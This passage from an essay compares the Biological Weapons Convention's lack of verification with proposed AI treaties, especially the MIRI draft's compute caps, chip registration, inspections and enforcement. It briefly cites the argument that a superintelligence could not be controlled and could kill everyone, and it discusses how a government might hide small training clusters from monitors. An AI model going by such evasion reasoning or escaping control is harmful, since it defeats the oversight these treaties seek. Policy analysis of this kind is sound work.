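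Zakaria and Naik (2025) wrote *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* for the International Science Council, which represents scientific bodies around the world. They say that no one can verify all biological research, and they warn against watching only the highest-security laboratories, because a network of small ones with AI design tools and desktop DNA synthesizers might be enough to develop a weapon. They propose that a designated body combine the yearly reports with health data, satellite images and other sources, and look for warning signs such as odd purchases or unusual outbreaks. On-site measures would supplement this monitoring.

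The body would then place each country on a scale from full compliance, through "in process of building compliance", to deliberate violation. This would be fairer to poor countries that lack the staff to regulate their laboratories, but less useful against a government that is lying. The outbreak at Sverdlovsk would have set off the alarm about unusual outbreaks, and the argument over access would have followed.

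The working group's negotiations have moved slowly. It missed its target of finishing in December 2025 and received three more weeks of meetings in 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of August delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, but no paragraph binds anyone until everyone accepts the whole report. Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States had withheld agreement on several points. One of the hardest disputes was over export controls, which some importing countries want the right to challenge. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the process "risks imploding".

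The last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, and delegates had five days to finish. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that António Guterres urged them to reach consensus that week so that a review conference could adopt the recommendations in 2027.

Even if states agreed on the draft, it would not bring inspections. Its main proposal on verification is another working group, which the 2027 conference would set up. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a dispute in February over what that group should discuss. The United States wanted it to concentrate on the bans in Article I and the duty to destroy weapons in Article II, while others wanted it to cover more of the treaty, including, in some cases, the promise to share peaceful technology. Delegates also argued over the draft's phrase "possible legally-binding measures".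 Some objected that a verification system works only if it is legally binding, while others thought that non-binding provisions could support a binding core.

The treaty has a permanent staff of four, who make up the BWC Implementation Support Unit. The 2022 conference raised the number from three, according to a background paper by the unit (2025). The unit organises meetings, collects the yearly reports and helps governments carry out the treaty, but it has no power to investigate. The organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention employs about 500 people.

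### Failure or norm

People who think the ban failed mainly cite the Soviet programme. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositaries, ran a vast weapons programme for most of the treaty's first two decades, and the treaty's procedures did nothing to uncover it. Fluegel calls the convention "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings". In recent years the US State Department has said that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, which both deny, and the treaty still offers no way to settle the matter.

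A ban without inspections also gives an innocent government no good way to clear itself. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine and became the first member of the convention to take a complaint to the Security Council under Article VI. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten Council members abstained. Most governments thought the charge was propaganda, but no inspectors went to the laboratories to refute it.

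Others argue that the ban created a shared belief that no decent state has such weapons, and that this norm has held. No government today openly claims to have them, whereas nuclear powers parade their missiles. CBW Events points out that biological weapons never spread as widely as many commentators had feared and gives the treaty much of the credit. The Soviet Union's behaviour offers some support for this view. It went to great trouble to hide its programme, and when Yeltsin acknowledged it, he ordered it closed rather than defending it as a legitimate deterrent.

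That no government claims to have biological weapons is weak evidence on its own, because the Soviet Union never claimed to have them either. Doubts about their usefulness may also explain why so few states seem to want them. Before there was any treaty, Nixon's advisers thought the weapons were unreliable and of little military use, and other governments may have agreed. But Soviet planners disagreed, so the drawbacks cannot have been obvious to everyone, and the prospect of disgrace probably put off some governments with a mild interest in the weapons.

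The norm did not restrain a government that badly wanted the weapons and could hide them. Inspections like those in the 2001 text might have worked somewhat better, at least at Biopreparat's supposedly civilian plants, where it would have been hard to pass off an unexplained production line as drug manufacturing. They would have been less likely to succeed at the army's laboratories, where officers could have called the work biodefence and kept inspectors out of the most sensitive rooms.

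## Which of these lessons apply to AI

The Soviet Union wanted germ weapons, could hide its work on them, and faced no inspectors. Whether an AI treaty would fare better than the Biological Weapons Convention depends on how much governments want the banned systems, how easily they could hide them, and when, if ever, they would let inspectors in.

### Military value

Nixon gave up biological weapons that his advisers thought nearly useless. Governments expect AI to help their economies and their armies, so they have more to lose from a ban. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviews attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient bans on poisoned arrows to modern treaties, and concludes that a weapon's military value matters most in whether states want to ban it. States weigh that value against how horrible the weapon seems. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering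 than poison gas, but the states that have them keep them because nothing else is as effective.

Scharre and Lamberth also list what makes a ban workable once states want one. It needs a clear rule that armies can follow in practice, a way to see whether others are following it, and as few indispensable members as possible. A ban on AI in general would be too unclear. A promise of "no AI" would be like a promise of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century, so they recommend looking for particular uses to ban. A ban on the most advanced models would have fewer indispensable members, since the United States and China lead the field.

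Nixon's reasons for giving up biological weapons apply poorly to autonomous weapons. Scientists could tell him that germ weapons were unpredictable by nature, but if a drone attacks the wrong people, its makers can promise better software. Drones also don't infect the army that launches them. They don't provoke the instinctive horror that disease does, and some people find them impressive. Campaigners have tried to change that with *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of tiny killer drones, but they may do better to compare autonomous weapons with poison gas.

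Armies thought gas was useful because even the threat of it slows enemy troops. Scharre and Lamberth write that most states gave it up anyway, partly because of the suffering it causes and partly because an enemy could retaliate in kind. The fear of retaliation seems to have mattered a great deal. Nazi Germany murdered people with gas but did not use it against armies that could retaliate. Bashar al-Assad used it on Syrians who had no way to retaliate in kind.

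The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets any member request a challenge inspection of another member, which can begin at 12 hours' notice (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The accused government cannot refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of the executive council can stop the inspection, whereas under the BWC a single permanent member of the Security Council can block an investigation.

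The chemical weapons ban shows that states can ban a weapon they consider useful, but it left the chemical industry in business, and the nuclear powers still had a stronger deterrent. A ban on superintelligence would stop some of the world's richest companies from building what they are working towards. The chemical precedent applies better to small antipersonnel drones, because armies have other ways to fight.

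Advocates of a superintelligence ban reply that the technology has no military value, because nobody could control it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes this case. An online supplement to the book, *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, concedes that a reckless government might go ahead if it believed it had a 95 per cent chance of gaining great power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. It argues that the real odds are far worse, and that a leader who understood them would not build superintelligence, just as they would not start a nuclear war.

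If every leader believed this, a treaty would need little policing. But American and Soviet planners disagreed about how useful germ weapons were, and one government's dissent was enough to undermine the BWC. The supplement accepts that some leaders may not be convinced and calls for monitoring and enforcement. It mistakenly mentions biological weapons treaties as a precedent for verification, but the BWC has no verification system. The argument also doesn't help with autonomous weapons, because the armies that want them expect to control them.

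### What inspectors could find

A germ weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory and fit into a few rooms. But companies train the most advanced AI models on thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that use a lot of electricity. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, relied on this difference in their 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

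The draft bans training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations (a one followed by 24 zeros), slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its leading models at the time. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer must disclose its code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs need no permission. The cap on further training of existing models is lower, at 10²³ operations, because nobody can withdraw the models that developers have already published.

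Governments would struggle to enforce these limits without knowing where the chips are. Members would have 120 days to find and register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and to move it to a declared site if necessary. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to go unregistered would train a banned model slowly. At the declared sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the work to check whether the owner had described it honestly. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. Other inspectors would track new chips from the factory.

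If a member suspected a secret site, it could request a challenge inspection, and the accused country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the executive council's approval. But the council would have to agree unanimously, and at first its only members would be the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of itself. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version published with Yudkowsky and Soares's book, leaves the decision to a majority of a 15-member council. That removes the veto but might make the two countries less willing to join.

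Under the MIRI draft, members would respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes on data centres. A single member could act on what it considered credible evidence, and the council would review whether the attack had been justified. This would make false accusations more dangerous than they are under the Biological Weapons Convention. When Russia accused the United States of running germ weapons laboratories in Ukraine, the matter ended with a vote in the Security Council. A similar accusation under the AI treaty could be used as a pretext for an air strike.

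The compute thresholds would also weaken with time, as developers find ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, after three years a run just under a fixed cap would match a model that originally took 216 times as much computing power. Scher and his colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year, which gives 27 times after three years.

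Some of today's best models are closer to the cap than outsiders had assumed. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. That is at most a hundred times the MIRI cap. If the treaty took effect now and efficiency kept rising sixfold a year, a legal training run could match such a model in under three years.

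A forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called Kaplan's figure "really bad news" for treaties that rely on monitoring computing power. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan had written about most of the models and that the strongest may have used more computing power. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, though he credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in models' abilities.

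The figure also affects how easily a government could cheat. By the MIRI draft's arithmetic, about 13,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in three months. Scher and his colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with around 10,000 such chips. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. With sixfold progress each year, the same model would need roughly 2,000 chips after one year and fewer than 400 after two. A government could use even fewer by running them for longer.

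The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient ways to train general-purpose models, ways to train across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations, while whistleblowers could claim asylum. Scher and his colleagues consider this feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. That count excludes the AI models that companies already use to write code and help with training. Scher and his colleagues also concede that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed.

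The draft allows research on medical AI and other narrow applications, but a method developed for one of those may also improve a general model. The BWC has much the same problem. Inspectors would have to judge what the work was for, and there would be no large building to reveal it. Large training runs are easier to find than biological weapons, but that advantage lasts only as long as the research limits hold.

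Scharre and Lamberth suggest that bans on new technology work better when they focus on a weapon's intended purpose, since technical details may change. The BWC has lasted partly because it does this. But inspectors cannot see intentions. A treaty that limits something they can count, such as chips, would be easier to check but may go out of date sooner.

Kaplan discusses an alternative that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a month earlier. It uses pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies would promise not to go beyond an agreed level until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. More efficient training would not weaken this limit, because loss measures the result of training, not the computing power used. But the measure leaves out the later training that teaches a model to write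 code or solve science problems. The limit would also be harder to police, because satellites cannot observe a model's loss.

Autonomous weapons are harder to check than large training runs, because software that recognises a vehicle or a person doesn't need a giant data centre. An autonomous missile may also look exactly like an ordinary one, and Scharre and Lamberth point out that an army could update the software of its whole fleet soon after the inspectors left. They suggest that states worried about swarms could ban all small armed drones, regardless of their software. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile, because checking which ones carried nuclear warheads would have been harder. The drawback is that armies would also have to give up small armed drones with human pilots, which Russell would allow.

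### What inspectors would learn

In 2001 American companies feared that inspectors would steal their secrets. AI companies have more reason to worry, because an inspector could take a whole model by copying its file, while a visitor to a drug factory cannot take away the fermenters. An inspector might also be able to write down a valuable training method on a single page of notes.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), a study done mainly on contract for OpenAI, says that nuclear powers have managed similar worries. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Other countries let inspectors and cameras near centrifuges whose designs were secret. Under New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design.

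Baker suggests that AI chips could keep a log of their activity that the owner could not alter unnoticed, so that inspectors could check for banned training without reading the model. Baker thinks this could reduce the problem to one that states have handled before, but only if engineers can make the method secure and affordable. Two years later, Scher and his colleagues knew of no significant progress and thought ideal versions might take another two to five years.

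Until then, the MIRI draft relies on inspectors at the site. The treaty's technical body would pass everything it learned to both the United States and China, so each government could study code from the other country's companies. The permitted runs would be fairly small and use approved techniques, which limits what a rival could learn from them. But the data centres would also hold the strongest existing models, and a corrupt or careless inspector might help someone steal one. Wasil and colleagues expect governments to accept about as much intrusion as they think the danger justifies, so a government that doubts the danger has little reason to risk such a theft.

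### Signing first and verifying later

The BWC's members have been trying for decades to add inspections to the treaty, without success. An AI weapons treaty without inspections would be quicker to negotiate, but its members might also struggle to add them later.

The nuclear record is more encouraging. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) started with research reactors and extended its inspections during the 1960s to every nuclear site a government declared. Iraq then came close to building a bomb in secret, partly in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. This became known only after the 1991 Gulf War, and dozens of states then gave the agency greater powers to look for hidden sites. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly moved from satellite monitoring to inspecting medium-range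 missiles, and then long-range ones.

But the nuclear agency had inspectors from early on, and their experience made governments more comfortable with the next step. The BWC had no inspectors and no organisation to employ them. Baker adds that the agency's members could adopt some changes by majority vote, while changes that national parliaments had to ratify took years longer and still don't apply everywhere.

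A modest first AI treaty might therefore grow, provided it included some inspectors and a way to extend their powers without every member's consent. Under the MIRI draft, for example, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the compute thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

How long members can wait also depends on how much harm a cheat could do in the meantime. The Soviet Union cheated on the BWC, but no germ war followed, and American planners had not expected such cheating to do much harm. If Miotti and Browne are right about superintelligence, one hidden project could kill everyone. Even if they are wrong and a superintelligence's owner could control it, other countries might have no defense against it. A secret fleet of autonomous drones could also kill a great many people, but the drones would not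 copy or improve themselves, and other armies could try to shoot them down.

Inspectors of AI would also have to work faster than nuclear inspectors do. Baker reports that in 2021 the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states under its fullest inspection agreements had undeclared nuclear material or activities. Nuclear inspectors can take their time because a country usually needs years to build a bomb. A secret training run might take a few months, and someone could copy the finished model before the inspectors arrived.

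Wasil and colleagues compared the BWC with the IAEA, the START nuclear treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group that coordinates export controls. They conclude that verification is essential. They argue that inspections were crucial to the nuclear and chemical agreements, and that the lack of inspections under the BWC let the Soviet Union cheat.

The same cases suggest that verification alone is not enough. An opposition group, not the inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Russia halted inspections under New START in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. The convention's members suspended some of Syria's rights, but stronger measures were up to the Security Council, where Russia protected Syria with its veto. The United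 States and China, the two countries an AI treaty would most need to restrain, also have vetoes.
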